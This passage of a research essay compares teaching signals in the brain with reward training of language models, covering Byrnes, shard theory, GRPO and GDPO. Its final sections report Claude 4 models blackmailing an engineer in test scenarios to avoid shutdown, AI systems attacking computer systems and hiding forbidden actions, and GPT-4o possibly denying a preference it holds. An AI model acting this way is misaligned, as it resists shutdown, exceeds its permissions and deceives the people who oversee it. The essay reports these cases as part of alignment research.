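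The essay also offers an alternative to the threat account of the tail of the striatum. The tail receives input from a part of the cortex that recognises objects, and Byrnes suggests that this circuit helps choose what to look at. An animal that spots a lion in the grass has looked in the right place but is in danger, so dopamine should rise in the tail while it falls in areas that plan. This would explain why air puffs have opposite effects on dopamine in the tail and the ventral striatum. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that mice still noticed the charging monster after losing dopamine in the tail of the striatum.

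In January 2023, Byrnes added a notice that the essay contained important errors. In a later comment he wrote that practically all of its neuroanatomy was at least partly wrong, and that he no longer remembered why he had believed its account of how the brain computes reward prediction errors. After a correction from the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw, he also stopped using Engelhard's maze recordings as evidence for separate signals of this kind. He mostly stands by the reasons why several signals would be useful. They make it plausible that evolution produced more than one, but they can't show which ones the brain has.

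### One decision from many predictions

Byrnes's later work divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and starts with almost no knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

In Byrnes's model, hundreds or thousands of predictors called Thought Assessors each forecast one innate response to a thought, such as goosebumps, tears or a sweet taste. Each learns from its own teaching signal. The steering subsystem combines their forecasts with the state of the body to produce a single signal, valence. A thought with positive valence persists and can lead to action, while the brain replaces a thought with negative valence with another.

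In this model, the rats suddenly approached the lever for salt because the steering subsystem overrode the predictor of valence. That predictor still forecast something unpleasant, but another predictor forecast the taste of salt, and the rats' bodies were short of salt.

Byrnes argues that the separate predictions must be combined into one signal because an animal has to do one thing at a time. Someone deciding between the couch and the gym must weigh comfort against health, and Byrnes says a single signal is the only solution he has heard of that makes sense to him. A bacterium seems to need a similar signal. It swims straight while conditions improve and turns in a random direction when they get worse, and Byrnes cannot see how it could seek food and avoid toxins without combining the two into one measure.

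An animal with a single reward signal can still pursue more than one thing. Byrnes gives the example of a reward equal to log(eating) + log(social status). With natural logarithms, an animal that has 1 unit of food and 4 of status gains 0.69 from another unit of food and 0.22 from another unit of status, so it looks for food. Once it has 5 units of food, another unit adds only 0.18, so it gains more by seeking status.

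Byrnes's argument is a version of the common-currency claim and faces the same objection, that people can settle some choices with heuristics instead of a common scale. But when needs conflict, one heuristic must still give way to another, and his argument is strongest in those cases. It doesn't support the broadcast claim, because his model combines a single valence signal with hundreds of teaching signals.

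A single scale also does not guarantee consistent preferences. In the first post of his *Valence* series (2023), Byrnes says that valence belongs to thoughts rather than actions. A person may find going to the gym appealing when they think of it as a way to keep a New Year's resolution, and unappealing when they think of it as a visit to a loud, cold and smelly room. Their choice then depends on which thought comes to mind.

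Byrnes is more pessimistic about AI than Pope and Turner are. He worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, if it is built on the same principles as the brain. He expects researchers to work out the brain's learning algorithm before they understand its steering subsystem. They would then train very capable systems with simple rewards, and the systems would develop drives unlike any human's, which Byrnes thinks would end in catastrophe. He therefore wants neuroscientists to work out the human reward function, including the parts that produce jealousy or concern for others. Developers could also send different errors to different parts of a network, as the brain may do, but Byrnes does not know whether any such scheme would keep an AGI under control.

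### Marblestone on training signals

Adam Marblestone, an AI and neuroscience researcher, supports much of this picture in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Modern AI depends on network architectures, learning rules and training signals, and he thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but neglected the signals. In 2016, he proposed that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. An animal can't learn from survival itself because the feedback would come too late, so it needs intermediate rewards suited to its way of life. Beavers might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and young squirrels might be drawn to acorns, even though the learning parts of their brains are very similar.

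Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. But those regions also run reflexes and regulate the body, so having many cell types isn't evidence of many teaching signals. The fruit fly is a better example of multiple teaching signals, with about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron supplying different compartments of its mushroom body. A signal can also depend on the situation. In songbirds, dopamine neurons signal errors when a male practises alone, but much less when he sings to a mate.

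One objection to copying the brain's many learning signals is what Sutton called the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with a great deal of computing power beat hand-crafted designs. Byrnes answered in 2021 that animals have to learn quickly. A program that plays Pac-Man can go on learning after a ghost eats it, but an animal usually gets no second chance. This explains why evolution might favour many signals, but it weakens the case for copying them, since developers can let an AI system fail millions of times. A stronger reason to copy them would be that they lead a system to learn better values, but nobody has shown this yet.

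Marblestone cautions that Byrnes's proposals are not fully worked out, either as biology or as algorithms, and that testing them would take large brain-mapping projects. The proposals matter most if future AI has a brain-like architecture that keeps learning throughout its life. If large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, don't need such an architecture, Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety.

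### Genes, reasoning and culture

Both shard theory and Byrnes's model assume that most of the brain learns from scratch. In 2021, Byrnes estimated that up to 96% of the human brain by volume does so. He noted that the brain can hold perhaps 10,000 times as much information as the genome, but admitted that he had not looked deeply into the evidence. Critics of shard theory point to twin studies, which find that political attitudes and other traits are partly heritable. They argue that the cortex can't be a blank slate if genes help determine what people care about.

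Turner accepts that genes affect learned values but denies that they specify them directly. The genome can't make people fear death by attaching fear to the right neurons, because which neurons will come to represent death isn't fixed in advance. But it could change how the brain learns. Suppose two children each receive five rewards of 1 for helping others. Both start by predicting a reward of zero and correct the prediction after each reward. The first child's prediction rises to 0.41 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the second's rises to 0.67 with a learning rate of 0.2. Twins would tend to share the learning rate, so the difference would be heritable even though neither child was born with a desire to help.

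This reply makes heritability compatible with learning from scratch, but also makes the theory harder to test. The essay *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* notes that a dog has most of the same brain parts as a person, yet would not acquire human values from a human upbringing. Shard theorists can attribute this to the dog's different reward circuitry, as Marblestone does for beavers and squirrels. But the more they rely on such differences, the less crude the circuitry can be.

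The same essay argues that shard theory describes conditioning well but leaves out much of the rest of human learning. People decide what to attend to, reason about their goals and restrain their impulses. Someone on a diet may reach for juice and then choose water, or recall hearing that diets are bad for mental health and take the juice. People also learn by imitation and from what others tell them, and the essay suggests that most of the ideas behind their long-term plans come from these sources rather than their own rewards.

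A shard theorist can answer that the diet is also a shard, one that favours healthy plans. The essay's objection is that if such shards reliably won, nobody would struggle to keep to a diet. This is a good objection to the view that shards that plan ahead will take over, but the basic theory requires only that shards compete.

Byrnes answers the point about reasoning more directly. He thinks a hunger striker's hunger and desire for freedom both come from innate drives in the end, though the striker may feel that the hunger comes from the body and the desire for freedom from reason. He argues that reasoning can show that freedom leads to something else, but cannot by itself make that thing desirable. He compares this with a game-playing program whose reward is always zero, which never begins to fight for justice however well it can plan.

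Even if Byrnes is right about where desires come from, learned values can change without a new reward. De Font Reaulx's 2026 slides give the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less. In this account, the brain uses reward signals as observations to infer how good things are, and reading a label can change that estimate too. Byrnes could say that the label brings other predictions to mind, about weight or other people's opinions, and that these lower the valence of eating the donut. Under either explanation, a researcher could not determine how much someone wants this donut by counting the signals that taught them to like donuts.

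### From the brain to AI

None of these theorists argues simply from the number of signals in the brain to the learned values of an AI system. The argument is tempting, though, and it needs five premises:

1. Teaching signals shape what a person comes to care about.
2. The brain uses several teaching signals, and some of them are not about reward.
3. The number of teaching signals determines how many learned values a learner has, or how unified they are.
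4. Training shapes the learned values of AI systems in much the same way.
5. A given AI system learns from only one signal.

It would follow that the system's learned values are more unified than a person's, and perhaps amount to a single goal.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Anyone who still believes that the brain broadcasts one reward error has to reject it at once, because people plainly care about many things. Those who accept several signals have little reason to believe it either, since every combination of signals and learned values is possible:

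| | Influences that act separately | Influences that the learner weighs on one scale |
|---|---|---|
| One teaching signal | Habits in different rooms that never compete | A simple TD learner that picks the action with the highest value |
| Several teaching signals | Fear of a predator and a taste for sugar, each with its own trigger | Predictions of food and water, weighted by current need |

How unified the learned values are depends on the teaching signals, the situations the learner meets, which of its circuits each signal reaches, and whether anything combines the results when it has to choose. In Pope and Turner's account, reward produces many learned values, though they don't specify how many signals carry it, while in Byrnes's, hundreds of signals contribute to a single decision.

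A more defensible premise is that teaching signals affect which experiences can change a learned value. For example, a child's wariness of a dog and habit of taking a certain route may be learned from different signals, and finding a cupboard empty may change neither. This premise would matter to developers who want to remove a learned value from an AI system, but it would not tell them how many values the system has.

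Even with that repair, the argument depends on premise 4. Recordings from mice and monkeys can't show how AI systems learn. To find that out, researchers have to train systems on known signals and examine what the systems then pursue.

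## What trained AI systems show about reward and learned values

Developers know exactly which signals they used to train a large language model, so it is easier to test in a language model than in a brain whether a single teaching signal produces a unified set of values. The evidence so far suggests that what a model is trained on matters more than how many signals train it.

### One number for each answer, one correction for each weight

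Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.2, the correction to that token's score is proportional to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the probability was 0.95, the correction is proportional to only 0.05. The action prediction error in the mouse experiments has the same form, and both depend on which token or action occurred, not on whether it was good.

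Reward usually comes later. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. Training then makes every token in the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

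GRPO's advantage resembles a reward prediction error, with the group's average reward as the prediction. But a TD learner computes a new error at each moment, while GRPO uses one number for the whole answer, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long and only one step was wrong.

That number does not change every part of the network in the same way. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which play a role similar to the strengths of connections between neurons. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the answer. In simplified form, the update is

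change in weight = learning rate × advantage × effect of the weight on the answer's log probability.

With a learning rate of 0.1, three weights might change as follows:

| Effect of the weight | Change if the advantage is 1.5 | Change if the advantage is −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| −0.2 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The broadcast claim is therefore true of this kind of training by design, but each weight receives its own correction. Different questions also involve different weights, so one scalar signal can teach a model to write poetry in one context and fix software in another. Language models also learn from a signal unrelated to reward during pretraining, so the premise that an AI system learns from only one signal is false, at least for language models.

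### Adding up several rewards

Developers often want several things from an answer. Suppose they score answers for usefulness, from 0 to 10, and give another point for using the requested format. They can add the two scores and then calculate the advantage, or standardise each score first (subtract its average and divide by its standard deviation) and then add the results. For four answers, the two methods give:

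| Answer | Usefulness | Format | Advantage if the scores are added first | Total if each score is standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.94 | 1.05 − 0.87 = 0.18 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 + 0.87 = 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −0.52 | −0.63 + 0.87 = 0.24 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.15 | −1.05 − 0.87 = −1.92 |

Adding the scores before standardising them ranks A first, because usefulness varies much more than format and so dominates the sum. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on a system that turns music into programs, warns of this problem with high-variance rewards. Standardising the scores before adding them ranks B first. It also ranks C slightly ahead of A, although C is nearly useless, because format now counts as much as usefulness. Developers who don't want this can give the standardised scores different weights.

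In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed standardising each reward separately, before adding them together, to preserve differences that GRPO loses. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, one of which earns nothing. GRPO gives the better answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), their method, gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. It then rescales the advantages across a whole batch of questions.

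GDPO still ends with one number per answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that this number scales the update as it does in GRPO. Combining the rewards can also hide differences between them. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the first two of three answers earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. Every answer has a total of 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. Under GDPO, the standardised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. With equal weights, these add up to zero for every answer, so GDPO would learn nothing either, although Liu and colleagues write that it would give these answers non-zero advantages.

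GDPO usually did better than GRPO. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to use software tools, rewarding it for correct calls and correct format. Over five runs, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, against 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also trained models to solve mathematics problems in no more than 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, one small model solved 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. Before this training it had solved 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers were too long, compared with 6.5% after GDPO. GRPO did slightly better on a few other tests with larger models. Other researchers have since adopted GDPO. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model to search for information.

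The mathematics experiments also showed that the weight on a reward poorly predicts what a model learns, so a developer who makes one reward count twice as much as another can't assume the model will learn to treat it as twice as important. Keeping answers short was easier than getting them right, so the small model earned almost the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell. In a larger model, halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers were too long. Rewarding short answers only if they were also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised the larger model's score on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

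### A separate learner for each need

Adding several advantages together before an update has almost the same effect as making a separate update for each reward and adding up the changes. For answer A, a weight with an effect of 0.4 changes in proportion to 0.18 × 0.4 under the first method and to 1.05 × 0.4 − 0.87 × 0.4 under the second, both of which equal 0.072. Separate signals make a real difference only if they reach different parts of a network or different learners.

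In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of simulated agent that had to keep several internal variables in balance, as an animal does with hunger and thirst. The first had a single network that predicted the value of each action from a combined reward. The second had a separate learner for each variable. The second agent learned from less experience and coped better with conditions it had not met in training. It also needed little of the random behaviour that programmers usually add to make an agent explore. One possible reason is that once the agent has met one need, another becomes more pressing, and the agent goes somewhere new to meet it.

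This is evidence that separate errors can be useful when needs conflict, as the reward-bases model also suggests. But the agents were small, and the experiment compared how well they learned, not how unified their learned values were. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a network on the same tasks and rewards. In one copy, the combined advantage would train the whole network. In the other, each reward would train a different part. They could then withdraw one reward and see whether the behaviour it had taught faded separately from the rest.

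### "Value" and "dopamine" neurons in language models

Even if a language model learns from a single number, it might contain something like its own reward system. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such a system in models that solve mathematics problems and other tasks. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, and they call each position in this list a neuron.

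The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the neurons in one layer whether the model would answer correctly. They trained it by TD learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then removed the neurons the probe relied on least. The probe still predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons left, and the researchers named these remaining neurons value neurons.

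To find dopamine neurons, the researchers divided the model's answers into paragraphs and had the model complete each answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If 2 of 10 completions were correct before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the chance of success rose from 0.2 to 0.8, a TD error of 0.6 without discounting. A second probe learned to predict these errors, and it again needed only a small share of the neurons. The researchers trained and tested this probe only on changes larger than 0.3, so the results give little evidence about smaller surprises. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a critical step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

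Xu and colleagues also silenced the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer by setting their activity to zero. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested, and to 1.2% in the worst case. Silencing the same number of random neurons left the average at 74.6%. In one of these layers, silencing value neurons also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests but hardly affected recall of facts. After value neurons in early layers were silenced, the dopamine neurons in later layers no longer tracked the TD error.

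These results suggest that the model's reasoning depends on the value neurons, but don't establish that this is because the neurons represent expected success. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and note that some of the neurons they chose may simply have unusually large activity. Silencing those could disrupt many calculations at once. The damage also has more chances to cause a mistake in a long argument than in recalling a fact, which may take only a few tokens.

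The value neurons were also only moderately good at predicting success before the model began its answer. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems. Question length alone averaged 0.62 and did better than the value neurons in one of the models.

Nobody has shown that language models learn from their so-called dopamine neurons. Xu and colleagues studied models whose weights stayed fixed. During reinforcement learning with an algorithm such as GRPO, a separate program scores the model's finished answers and calculates the update from those scores, without using the dopamine neurons as an error signal. A model can therefore represent how well it is doing without learning from that representation.

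Using the dopamine probe to choose among four possible continuations at each paragraph raised the average share of problems that three models solved to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random. The probe was used only to select text and did not change any weights.

A representation of expected success does not show that a model wants to succeed, or that it wants reward. But it is relevant to Turner's argument, which is that reward strengthens whatever a network was already computing. If a model computes its chance of success while it works, reward could strengthen any part of the network that uses this estimate to choose what to do.

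### Do a model's preferences fit one scale?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of language models are consistent enough to fit a single scale. They drew pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer. They asked each question several times, presenting the two outcomes in both orders.

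The researchers then looked for the utilities that best explained each model's answers. They let the utility of each outcome vary randomly around an average, so that outcomes with similar averages would produce mixed answers. For example, if one outcome has an average utility of 1, another has an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, a model should prefer the first 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this description better. If a model's preferences were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would produce circular preferences, as in the example of the three flats. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The researchers also predicted the utilities from activity inside the models, with greater accuracy in larger models.

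A common scale implies exchange rates, just as it did for monkeys choosing between juices. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N units of a good with the equation

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

Suppose a is 1 for two goods, while b is 0 for the first and 2.3 for the second. Ten units of the first have a utility of ln(10), or about 2.3, the same as one unit of the second, so the exchange rate is ten to one. Using this method, the researchers found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that the model may deny this preference if asked directly.

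This is evidence of a common scale for one kind of choice, but, as Hayden and Niv argued about the brain, consistent choices alone don't show that the chooser uses such a scale. It is more plausible that a model uses one if the utilities can be predicted from its internal activity. To show that it does, the researchers would also have to change that activity and show that the model's choices changed accordingly.

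The questions were also very similar. Each one presented two outcomes and asked for a single letter, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have the same preferences while managing someone's email or writing software. Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide inconsistency, because a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. When the researchers asked open questions instead, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility only slightly more than 60% of the time.

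If models have a common scale, it may come from pretraining rather than reward. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because developers pretrain them on much of the same text. A model could learn consistent preferences by predicting what people write, before it receives any reward.

### Good behaviour that depends on the setting

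Alignment training offers a more practical test of how unified a model's learned values are. A model that has learned a general concern for honesty or people's welfare should behave well in situations its training did not include.

Some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models failed this test, sometimes blackmailing an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main cause was a gap in the models' safety training, not a reward that had accidentally encouraged blackmail. Nearly all of that training used conversations without software tools, whereas the test gave the model tools and a goal. The researchers think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI had a name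 other than Claude.

The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved across three kinds of scenario:

| Examples used in training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
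| More of these examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was the least like the test, since the user, rather than the model, faced the dilemma. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader audit of behaviour.

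In all these experiments, the model learned from the same kind of teaching signal, by predicting the tokens of example answers, as in pretraining. Yet some examples changed its behaviour much more broadly than others, depending on their content, particularly whether they explained why an action was right. This is strong evidence against the premise that the number of teaching signals determines how unified learned values are.

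Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character in the documents. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the tests could have missed other kinds of misbehaviour.

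Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post about the work of a research team at Anthropic, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post sets out the team's plans rather than reporting an experiment, but it mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

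In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results from having AI systems devise training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the AI systems had not used in developing them, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are consistent with Lindsey, because each method targeted one problem that researchers already knew how to measure. Training can make a model less deceptive across many tests without giving it learned values that prevent a problem nobody has thought to test for.

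### How language models differ from brains

A language model may resemble people because it learned from their writing rather than because it learns the way they do. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o choices between $1,000 immediately and other sums later. The value it placed on later money fell with delay along a hyperbolic curve, as it often does in people. GPT-4o has none of the dopamine neurons that may help explain this pattern in people, but it has learned from a great deal of text by people who value money this way.

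Pretraining also changes the role of reward. Unlike the baby in shard theory's juice example, a language model already has detailed knowledge of friendship, revenge and blackmail before developers train it with reward, so reward can make existing patterns of behaviour more or less likely instead of building them from almost nothing. Where reward has little effect, the model may revert to behaviour learned in pretraining, as Kutasov and colleagues think happened in the blackmail tests.

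Language models also have no bodily needs, so nothing like the rats' sudden need for salt automatically changes how much each reward counts. After training ends, a model usually receives no reward and its weights stay the same. A user's instructions can still change what it tries to do from one conversation to the next, but this change doesn't involve a prediction error.

Backpropagation corrects each weight according to its effect on the model's output, through all the layers in between. This is much more precise than the way dopamine is thought to change connections in the striatum. In a language model, backpropagation already serves much of the purpose that Byrnes attributed to local rewards in the brain, so a mouse may need a separate signal to learn about threats even if a language model doesn't.
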